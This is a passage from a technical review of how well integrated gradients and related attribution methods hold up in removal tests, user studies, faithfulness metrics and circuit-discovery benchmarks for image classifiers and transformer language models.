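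The surviving negative scores seem to explain part of IG's failure, but clearly not all of it. In one case that Cai and colleagues illustrate, removing pixels by the size of their scores, regardless of sign, took accuracy 6% below random removal, as a good method should. They also ran a version that needed less computation on all three datasets, retraining only the network's final layer. On the digits, IG's ranking by size cut accuracy to 11.35%, which a network would get by always answering "1", compared with 32.9% for random removal. Accuracy on STL-10 was 13.2% with IG and 15.3% with random removal. On CIFAR-10, IG was no better than random removal, at 19.7% compared with 19.1%. This version changes the retraining as well as the ranking, so it does not measure the effect of sign alone.

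The case for the new tests is also somewhat circular. Cai and colleagues count it in the tests' favour that they rank IG first, as IG's theory predicts. A test chosen partly because it gives this ranking is weak evidence that the theory is right.

### The failure on a Swin transformer

In the same paper, Cai and colleagues got a result that goes against the expectation when they applied the final-layer version to two networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 (a conventional image network) and Swin-T (a transformer). The table shows accuracy with half the pixels gone. "Kept" means they kept the highest-scoring half, and "removed" means they took out the half with the largest scores, whether positive or negative.

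| Method | ResNet-50, kept | ResNet-50, removed | Swin-T, kept | Swin-T, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1% | 38.1% | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| Plain gradient | 32.4% | 27.7% | 43.3% | 49.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 31.9% | 18.5% | 42.0% | 24.1% |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 43.4% | 24.2% | 50.3% | 46.7% |
| IG | 50.1% | 20.9% | 52.0% | 48.0% |

On ResNet-50, integrated gradients (IG) clearly outperforms random pixel selection, both when the pixels it ranks highest are kept and when they are removed. On Swin-T, keeping those pixels beats keeping random ones by less than seven points, and the network does slightly better after losing them than after losing random ones. Cai and colleagues describe the Swin-T result as a collapse, which is fair for removal but a little strong for keeping.

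One of two suggested causes is saturation. If the output levels off early on the path, the gradient at most of the evenly spaced points resembles the gradient at the input, so IG becomes little more than the gradient multiplied by the input. IG and gradient-times-input have similar figures on Swin-T, which fits this explanation.

The other possible cause is interaction between features. For f = (x₁ − x₂)², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the two features are always equal, so both gradients are zero all along the path. Both features therefore score zero, even though changing either one alone would change the output.

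There is no direct evidence for either cause, but results from two variants of IG suggest that the path is the problem. Adding noise to the points on the path raised the "kept" figure on the transformer Swin-T from 52.0% to 68.5%, and averaging over many baselines raised it to 65.3%. On ResNet-50, adding noise helped less and averaging over baselines did not help. Checking IG on ResNet-50 would not have warned a user that it would do so badly on Swin-T.

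### Rewriting the text instead of damaging it

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh avoid both retraining and damaged inputs by having a second language model, the editor, rewrite the text. The attribution method first picks the 10% of tokens (words or parts of words) that it ranks as most important to the first model's answer. The editor replaces them with new words meant to change that answer. If the answer stays the same, the editor replaces 20% of the tokens, and so on up to 50%. A good attribution method should find the tokens that matter, so that a small edit is enough. The rewritten texts were mostly natural. For the instruction-tuned model, 1% to 11% of them counted as off-data.

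The table gives the average share of tokens replaced for the fine-tuned Gemma-2b, over 200 texts per dataset, with one of the three editors. A lower share is better.

| Method | Film review sentences | Full film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 33.5% | 29.1% | 42.9% |
| Erasing one token at a time | 35.5% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 40.5% | 36.1% | 43.1% |
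| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| Random | 44.6% | 43.8% | 44.0% |
| IG | 45.7% | 43.3% | 43.8% |

Integrated gradients did about as well as random choice, and the other two editors gave similar results. For the instruction-tuned model, the leading methods beat random choice by a much smaller margin, and on the news topics no method beat it consistently.

The researchers got this apparently severe failure while running IG with unfavourable settings. They used five steps, although IG's inventors recommend at least 20. In the one-ReLU example, five steps give a score of 0.8 instead of 1. They also used a list of zeros as the baseline, which doesn't correspond to any word.

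The way they combined scores may matter more. They wanted to know why the model preferred one answer to another. Because IG is linear, the right score for that is the first answer's score minus the second's. But they rescaled each vector of scores to the same length before subtracting, which breaks completeness and can change the order of the tokens. They did the same with KernelSHAP, the other method that performed about as well as random, but not with the three methods that did better. The experiment is good evidence that the size of the gradient is useful on these tasks, but much weaker evidence about IG computed properly.

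### Misleading the metrics

A dishonest developer can exploit the off-data problem to make both the explanation and the test misleading. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) studied models that make credit and crime decisions from a protected feature, such as race or gender, but switch to a harmless "foil" feature on altered, unrealistic inputs. Earlier researchers had designed the models this way to fool SHAP and LIME, which rely on altered inputs.

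Rawal and colleagues wrote correct explanations by hand that named the protected feature, and false ones that named a foil, then tested whether two common faithfulness metrics scored the correct ones higher. The first metric alters the feature that an explanation ranks highest and gives a higher score when the output changes more. It failed to score the correct explanation higher in 3 of 10 cases. In one credit model, it gave the false explanation 0.148 and the correct one 0.032. The second metric alters the features ranked as unimportant and gives a higher score when the output changes less. It failed in 7 of 10 cases.

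These figures come from attacks on SHAP and LIME, not IG, but they undermine the common practice of defending any attribution by reporting that it scored well on such a metric. Rawal and colleagues add that a suitable choice of alteration can make the first metric agree perfectly with SHAP or with LIME, so whoever chooses the alteration can determine which method scores better.

The AXE metric evaluates explanations without altering any inputs. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds real people who are similar on those features, and checks whether the model's decisions about them predict its decision in the case being explained. In its developers' tests, AXE scored the correct explanation higher in all 10 cases.

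### Planted faults and human testers

A more practical test is whether attributions help someone find a fault in a network. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then classified empty skies and forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

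The researchers compared each method's maps with an ideal map that put all the credit on the background. IG's maps had a structural similarity of 0.70 to the ideal, the highest of 15 methods, while random noise scored almost zero. Noise is easy to beat, though, and the watermark experiment of Clark and colleagues suggests that a network trained without the shortcut would have been a better comparison. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a similar experiment with aeroplanes against blue skies. In one example, IG marked both the aeroplane and the sky, while a smoothed and squared version of IG marked the sky. IG's map may be right if the network used both.

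Mislabelled data was harder to detect. Adebayo and colleagues swapped 10% of the training labels, then compared the maps for mislabelled images with maps from a network that had learned the correct labels. The structural similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. They also gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other things, such as digits. IG's maps looked similar to those from a network trained on clothing, with a structural similarity of about 0.7, but the rank correlation was zero. The randomisation test showed the same mismatch between visual similarity and rank correlation.

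In the user study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw images, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the product. With either plain gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both networks.

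Most participants noticed that the maps for the faulty network highlighted something unexpected, but many didn't reject the network for that reason. They firmly rejected networks with wrong labels or a scrambled top layer, usually because the predictions were visibly wrong. People who know what a terrier looks like hardly need a map to spot a wrong prediction, so the study, which was also small, may understate the value of maps in unfamiliar tasks. Still, IG had the best similarity score for marking the background but didn't help the typical participant.

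In these experiments, the researchers knew what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that explanations often confirm a shortcut someone already suspects but are poor at revealing an unexpected one. An engineer searching for unknown faults has no suspected shortcut to check.

### Passing a test with misleading scores

For each of these tests, one can construct scores that would pass and still mislead the reader.

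| Test | Misleading scores that would pass |
|---|---|
| Scrambling the weights | IG's scores with every sign reversed. They change exactly as much as the real ones. |
| Removing features without retraining | Scores from a search for the pixels whose replacement confuses the network most. |
| Keeping the top features and retraining | Scores that mark a different corner of the image for each predicted class. The position of the surviving pixels gives the class away. |
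| Rewriting the text | Scores that pick the words easiest to turn into the opposite verdict, even if the model ignored the originals. |
| Predicting decisions from similar real cases | Scores for a stand-in, such as a postcode that tracks race exactly, when the model uses race itself. |
| Finding a planted background | A fixed map that marks the edges of every picture and never uses the network. |

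Nobody would seriously propose most of these methods, and running several tests together would catch many of them. IG can pass for less contrived reasons. On the network built by hand to make IG fail, it could do well on a test that kept the top-scoring atoms, although it rarely separated the relevant atoms from the rest exactly.

Removal tests also replace a feature entirely, much as IG compares an input with a baseline. They do not cover small changes from the feature's current value, for which Bilodeau and colleagues found IG little better than guessing. A lender who chose IG for its results in removal tests would still have no evidence that it can be used to identify what a rejected applicant should change.

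## Comparisons with direct interventions inside language models

Researchers can test attributions in a language model by changing one part of the network while it runs and measuring how the answer changes. This is more direct than removing words from the input. Gradients give a quick estimate of the change, and IG is meant to give a more accurate one, so the scores from both can be checked against the measured change.

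Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information between words, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position in the text separately. Researchers look for a circuit, the small set of components and connections that accounts for most of the model's performance on a given task. A popular task is to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went home, and Tom gave the keys to", where the right answer is "Anna".

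### From patching to gradients

Activation patching tests one component at a time. The researcher runs the model on two sentences that differ in one respect, such as a swapped name, and saves the component's output on each, a and a′. They then run the first sentence again with a′ in place of a. If M summarises the answer, for example as the model's score for "Anna" minus its score for "Tom", the component's effect is

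effect = M(a′) − M(a)

Every component needs its own run, which becomes expensive when a large model has billions of connections. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a

When a is a list of numbers, the score is the sum of each change multiplied by its own gradient. Scoring the whole model takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores a connection the same way, using the change in the sending component's output and the gradient at the receiving component's input.

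Like any single gradient, this estimate can fail because of saturation. EAP-IG therefore averages the gradient over several steps, usually five:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) × average of ∂M/∂a over the steps

There are two common ways to take the steps. EAP-IG-inputs blends the numbers that represent the first sentence's words into those of the second and runs the whole model at each step. EAP-IG-activations blends the activations one layer at a time, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers.

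One can also apply IG while moving only one component from a to a′. By completeness, the IG score then equals M(a′) − M(a), apart from the error due to a finite number of steps. Activation patching finds the same number with one forward run, so this version of IG is useful mainly as a check. EAP-IG-inputs saves computation because the same few runs score every component, but a component's score is not guaranteed to match its effect.

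### IG on the circuit benchmark

The largest comparison comes from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark with four models of up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks are the name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. An attribution method ranks the connections, and the researchers keep only the highest-ranked ones. They replace the signals on all the others with signals from a second input that calls for a different response. They then compare how strongly the circuit and the full model prefer the right answer:

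faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does. The researchers calculated faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. They reported the average faithfulness over this range (CPR, where higher is better) and the average distance from 1 (CMD, where lower is better). They also trained a model to contain a known circuit and measured how well each method separated that circuit's connections from the rest, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

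The table averages CPR and CMD over 11 combinations of model and task.

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) | AUROC on the known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1.30 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

EAP-IG-inputs had a higher CPR than EAP in all 11 cases, and Mueller and colleagues judge it the best method they tested overall. But its lead on CMD is tiny and comes from one case, the name task on Qwen-2.5, where it cut the distance from EAP's 0.15 to 0.02. Without that case, EAP would be slightly ahead on CMD.

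A high CPR also does not guarantee that a circuit is faithful to the model. For the name task on Gemma-2, EAP-IG-inputs scored 3.20 because its circuits left out connections that work against the right answer, and so preferred that answer far more strongly than the model did. Such circuits are still useful for finding the parts that help. CPR takes account of the sign of each score, while the CMD results rank connections by size alone, so the extra steps may help mainly by separating connections that support the answer from those that oppose it.

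*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes other teams' attempts to beat these results. Three teams entered eight methods, and the strongest entries built on EAP-IG. One averaged the scores from EAP, both forms of EAP-IG and a method that learns which connections to prune, raising CPR for the name task on GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.43. Another team noticed that some connections had positive EAP-IG scores on one sample of prompts and negative scores on another from the same task. Filtering out these connections and using a better way to choose among the rest improved CPR over EAP-IG-inputs in seven of nine cases. EAP-IG is therefore a good starting point, but the sign of an individual score can depend on the prompts used.

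### When attribution patching gets the direction wrong

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports a result more strongly in IG's favour. McCann trained five copies of a tiny two-layer transformer to check sequences of brackets, replaced the output of each component with its average, and measured how much the model's error rose. The correlation between attribution patching's predictions and these effects was negative for three copies (−0.22, −0.19 and −0.63) and positive for two (0.11 and 0.59). With IG over 32 steps, the correlation was above 0.9995 for all five. On Pythia-70m, a small public language model, the correlations were 0.05 for attribution patching and 0.98 for IG.

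Attribution patching can mispredict the effect of replacing an activation because training pushes a model towards a minimum of its error, where the slope is small and mostly noise. Suppose the error is a², and a component's activation is −0.1. Replacing it with an average of 1 raises the error from 0.01 to 1, an increase of 0.99. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient at −0.1, which is −0.2, by the change in activation, 1.1, and so predicts a fall of 0.22. IG multiplies the same change by the average gradient between −0.1 and 1, which is 0.9, and gets the correct increase of 0.99.

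McCann changed one component at a time, so completeness guaranteed that IG would match the measured effect, apart from the error from using 32 steps. As McCann acknowledges, the near-perfect correlation therefore confirms only that the software works. This limitation doesn't affect the evidence against attribution patching. A harder test used IG scores from one copy of the model to predict effects in the others, after aligning their internal coordinates, and the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69. These correlations depend on how alike the copies are as well as on IG.

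Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the same error in models with up to 9 billion parameters. If the activation is a single number, calculus gives

effect = (a′ − a) × M′(a) + ½ (a′ − a)² × M″(a) + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first term. In the a² example, the second term is 1.21, which corrects the estimate from −0.22 to 0.99. Earlier corrections estimated the curvature M″ from the component's own activation function (its local curvature). Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature comes from the network downstream of the component. The curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on local curvature made the estimates worse than no correction.

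These errors can hide an important component. A GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest measured effect on the name task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. A researcher who examined only the 20 heads it ranked highest would have missed this one.

Zhang and Wang tested integrated gradients, moving one component at a time over ten steps. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest effects, as a share of the range of measured effects.

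| Model and task | Attribution patching | IG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 63.9% |

IG had a smaller error than attribution patching in all nine cases where the researchers compared them. Completeness implies that IG's error should shrink towards zero as the number of steps grows, but for the name task on Pythia-410M it was 17.3% with 10 steps and about 18.5% with 35. The patch the researchers measured may therefore differ in some detail from the change IG followed, so the table is better evidence for IG's advantage over attribution patching than for the size of IG's errors.

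IG is also slow. Zhang and Wang estimate that it would take about 25 days on a graphics processor for each task on an 8-billion-parameter model, and they recommend adding the curvature term instead. By their count, IG needs ten backward passes per head and the correction needs two. But activation patching needs only one forward run per head and is exact, so it looks like the better choice for measuring a single head. Their results also don't apply to EAP-IG, which changes all the activations at once.

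### Redundant components

Attribution patching can also be wrong about a component's importance in a way that a better estimate of its individual effect wouldn't fix. If two components do the same job, removing either one changes nothing because the other still does it, but removing both can stop the model from giving its original answer.

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found strong signs that a gradient-based score can mislead about which components a transformer relies on. The transformers had 16 attention heads and four MLPs, and were trained either to reverse a list of numbers or to sort it. Ye scored each component by the size of the gradient with respect to its weights, a common guide to pruning, but did not test integrated gradients or attribution patching. Ye then compared this score with the fall in accuracy after replacing the component's output with its average.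 The rank correlation was 0.72 for reversing but only 0.27 for sorting, and it was −0.18 for one of the ten sorting networks. Replacing outputs with zeros instead gave similar correlations of 0.73 for reversing and 0.34 for sorting.

In the sorting networks, the components that the gradient overrated were mostly heads in the early layers. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8. There were 35 overrated heads in ten networks, so if Ye removed all of those in each network, the separate drops would add up to about 11 points, and the joint drop was about four times as large. Ye describes it as 14 times what the separate results predict, which is an overstatement because it compares the joint drop with the average for one component instead of the sum.

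That is still clear evidence of redundancy, and it makes the gradient look better than the correlation of 0.27 does. The heads with large gradients did matter, but only as a group. Removing one head at a time was at least as misleading here as the score.

### Attention that repairs itself

Redundancy can also make gradients too small. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) traced one cause to softmax, the function that attention heads use to turn scores into weights. Because the weights must sum to 1, the other words gain weight when one word's score falls.

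Suppose an attention head gives three words scores of 5, 5 and 0, and the values it copies from them are 1, 1 and 0. The first two words each get almost half the weight, so the output is close to 1.

| Scores | Output |
|---|---|
| 5, 5, 0 | 0.997 |
| −5, 5, 0 | 0.993 |
| 5, −5, 0 | 0.993 |
| −5, −5, 0 | 0.013 |

Lowering either score alone reduces the output by 0.003, since nearly all the weight moves to the other word, which carries the same information. Lowering both reduces it by 0.98, whereas the effects measured separately would suggest a joint reduction of less than 0.01.

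The gradient fails for the same reason. Raising the first score takes weight from the second, and the gain and loss almost cancel. At the starting point the slope is about 0.0017 for each score, so attribution patching predicts that lowering both by 10 will reduce the output by 0.03. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient with respect to a score is always close to zero when the words with substantial weight contribute the same thing to the answer. They compare this to a firing squad, an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If two soldiers shoot and either shot would kill, stopping either one would not save the victim, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither is responsible.

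Averaging along a path helps only if the path moves the redundant components together. If IG moves the first score from 5 to −5 and leaves the second at 5, completeness requires the attribution to be 0.003, the same as the effect of the single ablation. Using more steps only brings the estimate closer to 0.003. If IG moves both scores together, the path goes through points where neither word can compensate for the other, and each word gets an attribution of 0.49. Five steps are enough to get this result.

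EAP-IG-inputs takes a joint path, because blending two sentences changes all the scores at once. This may partly explain why it beats EAP on CPR, though Edin and colleagues' proof concerns the gradient at a single point and they did not isolate how IG handles repair. A joint path can also mislead. A point halfway between "Anna" and "Tom" is not a word, so the model's response there may not resemble its response to any real sentence, as with the half-present atoms in the hand-built networks. Components that move together can also hide each other's influence, as the two features of (x₁ − x₂)² did.

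Edin and colleagues found this kind of repair in every text they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per text depending on the model and dataset. Their remedy, GIM, changes how gradients pass backwards through the network. In softmax, it spreads the weights more evenly before calculating the gradients. Words that had less weight and carry different information then count for more, which keeps the gains and losses from cancelling. GIM also treats the network's rescaling of signals as fixed, and halves gradients where two signals that depend on the same earlier component are multiplied together. On the MIB tasks, GIM's average CPR was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs. On CMD, the two methods performed about equally.

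Zhang and Wang reached nearly the opposite conclusion about GIM. When they compared its scores with the measured effects of individual components, it was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Both findings can be right, because GIM is meant to estimate the effect of changing several components together, and Zhang and Wang changed one at a time. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the right estimate depends on the question. An engineer who wants to delete one head needs to know its separate effect, which may really be zero, while a researcher studying how the model reaches its answer also needs to find both copies of a redundant mechanism.

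### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that expresses a layer's activity as a combination of many features, most of them inactive for any given text. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a recognisable concept. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether IG can identify which of these features influence the smallest GPT-2 model.

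The researchers trained two simple classifiers, one linear and one MLP, on sentences from film reviews to predict from GPT-2's features whether a review was positive. They used IG to score each feature's contribution to the classifier. They then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2, one at a time, and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They calculated two rank correlations between the IG scores and these effects, one using only their sizes and the other including their signs.

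| Score | Size, linear | Size, MLP | Direction, linear | Direction, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.256 | 0.278 | −0.054 | −0.046 |
| SHAP | 0.256 | 0.279 | −0.054 | −0.157 |
| Gradient at the input, times the change from the baseline | 0.256 | 0.197 | −0.054 | −0.031 |
| The classifier's own weights | 0.096 | −0.011 | 0.410 | not applicable |

The correlations between IG's scores and the size of features' effects were modest but statistically significant. IG predicted the direction of those effects no better than chance, so its scores would not have helped someone choose which features to strengthen to make GPT-2 more positive.

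This is weaker evidence against IG than it looks, because the researchers used IG to explain the classifiers but measured effects on GPT-2 itself. A classifier can use a feature as a sign of a positive review even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose its next word. In that case, IG could be right about the classifier and still fail the test.

The way the researchers averaged the scores probably matters more. They used the average over 100 training sentences as the baseline and then averaged each feature's signed scores over 2,000 other sentences. For the linear classifier, the result is

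average score = weight × (average over the 2,000 sentences − average over the 100 sentences)

Both sets are random samples from the same collection of reviews, so the difference in the brackets is mostly chance. If a feature has a weight of 2 and averages of 0.31 and 0.30, its score is 0.02. If a different sample of 100 sentences averaged 0.32 instead of 0.30, the score would be −0.02, even with the same classifier and GPT-2. The classifier's weights do not include this random difference, which helps to explain why they predicted direction much better than IG did. The MLP results use the same baseline and averaging, so they probably have a similar problem.

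Scores for single sentences avoid this problem with averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested them with SHAP, which is identical to IG for the linear classifier. They found a correlation with direction of about 0.14, even when they counted only features active in the sentence. This is better than the correlation for averaged scores but still weak.

The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. The averaged scores distinguished the features that changed from others fairly well when the edit added a clause expressing an opinion (AUROC 0.79), but only about as well as guessing when it deleted the one emotional word in a sentence (AUROC 0.51). The researchers suggest that a deletion may spread small changes over many features.

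When the classifier was an MLP, IG, SHAP and the single-gradient score agreed with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much more than any of them agreed with the measured effects. The text experiments suggested that comparing several methods can reveal a manipulated model, but agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are accurate when they all use the same classifier, baseline and averaging.

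### From attributions to learned ablations

Some researchers working on parameter decomposition have replaced attributions with ablation. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into a sum of simpler parts, with the aim that only a few parts matter for any one input. This requires knowing which parts the network uses on each input.

The first version of the method, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), used plain gradients rather than IG to compute attributions. The paper lists inaccurate attributions as one possible reason the method was hard to tune, because gradients become unreliable when a softmax saturates. It suggests IG or learned masks as possible remedies.

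The next version replaced attributions with learned masks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) gives two reasons for the change: attributions are often poor approximations of causal importance, and they sometimes fail basic sanity checks. For the second reason, it cites the weight-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, which is an odd argument against the first version because the plain gradient passed that test. The first reason is stronger, and the examples of saturation and redundancy support it.

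Their method defines importance as the degree to which one cannot remove a part. A small network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each part on each input. The method then multiplies the part by a random number

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is drawn evenly between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays intact. A part with g = 0 can shrink by any amount, including almost to nothing. Training rewards the system for keeping the original output under these random masks, and for making the values of g as small as possible.

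Because the masks affect many parts at once, the method can detect redundancy that single ablations miss. Suppose two parts are copies of each other and the model needs at least one. If both have g = 0, some masks will shrink both and damage the output, so training must raise at least one g. The lowest-loss solution would keep one copy and mark the other as removable. The choice between them could be arbitrary, but the method would not mark both as removable.

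The method recovered the known mechanisms of small models almost perfectly, with less tuning than its predecessor. But the new version also uses simpler parts and no longer requires the user to choose in advance how many are active, so this result does not show how much the attributions contributed to the earlier method's problems. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attribute one of the earlier method's mistakes to a poor choice of that number. They did not try a version with IG, so their decision is not evidence that IG would have performed badly.

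Random masks can miss rare combinations of ablations that severely disrupt the output. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore search for the most disruptive masks and train against those. They applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is small by current standards but far larger than the earlier test models. Once ablation has identified the parts, they still use gradient attributions to map how those parts influence one another.

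### How reliable is ablation?

Ablation is an imperfect standard for judging IG because the result depends on what replaces the removed component's output. Zeros or an average may give the rest of the network a signal it never normally receives. The component's output on a second sentence is a more natural replacement, but the choice of sentence affects which components the experiment finds. If the second sentence swaps two names, the experiment finds components that distinguish those names, but it may miss components that both sentences need, such as those that detect that a name should come next.

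*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that different ways of altering the input produce different circuits for the same task, and that a circuit found with one sentence template does not always work for paraphrases. In MIB, plain attribution patching also did better with signals from a second sentence than with averages, with a CMD of 0.03 compared with 0.29 for the name task on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because MIB also uses signals from a second sentence to test the circuits.

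Even exact measurements of each connection do not always produce the best circuit. For the name task on GPT-2, activation patching had a CMD of 0.02, slightly better than the 0.03 for EAP-IG-inputs. On Qwen-2.5, it scored 0.49, while EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.02. On the model with a known circuit, activation patching had an AUROC of 0.28, worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain the poor scores. They also point out that it measures each connection separately, whereas the benchmark removes many at once.

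Testing every combination of components is impractical. Even the 20 components in Ye's networks form 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups. When an IG score disagrees with a single ablation, the score may be wrong, or another component may have compensated for the removed one. To find out which, a researcher has to remove the component together with those that might compensate for it, and so first needs some idea of which those are.
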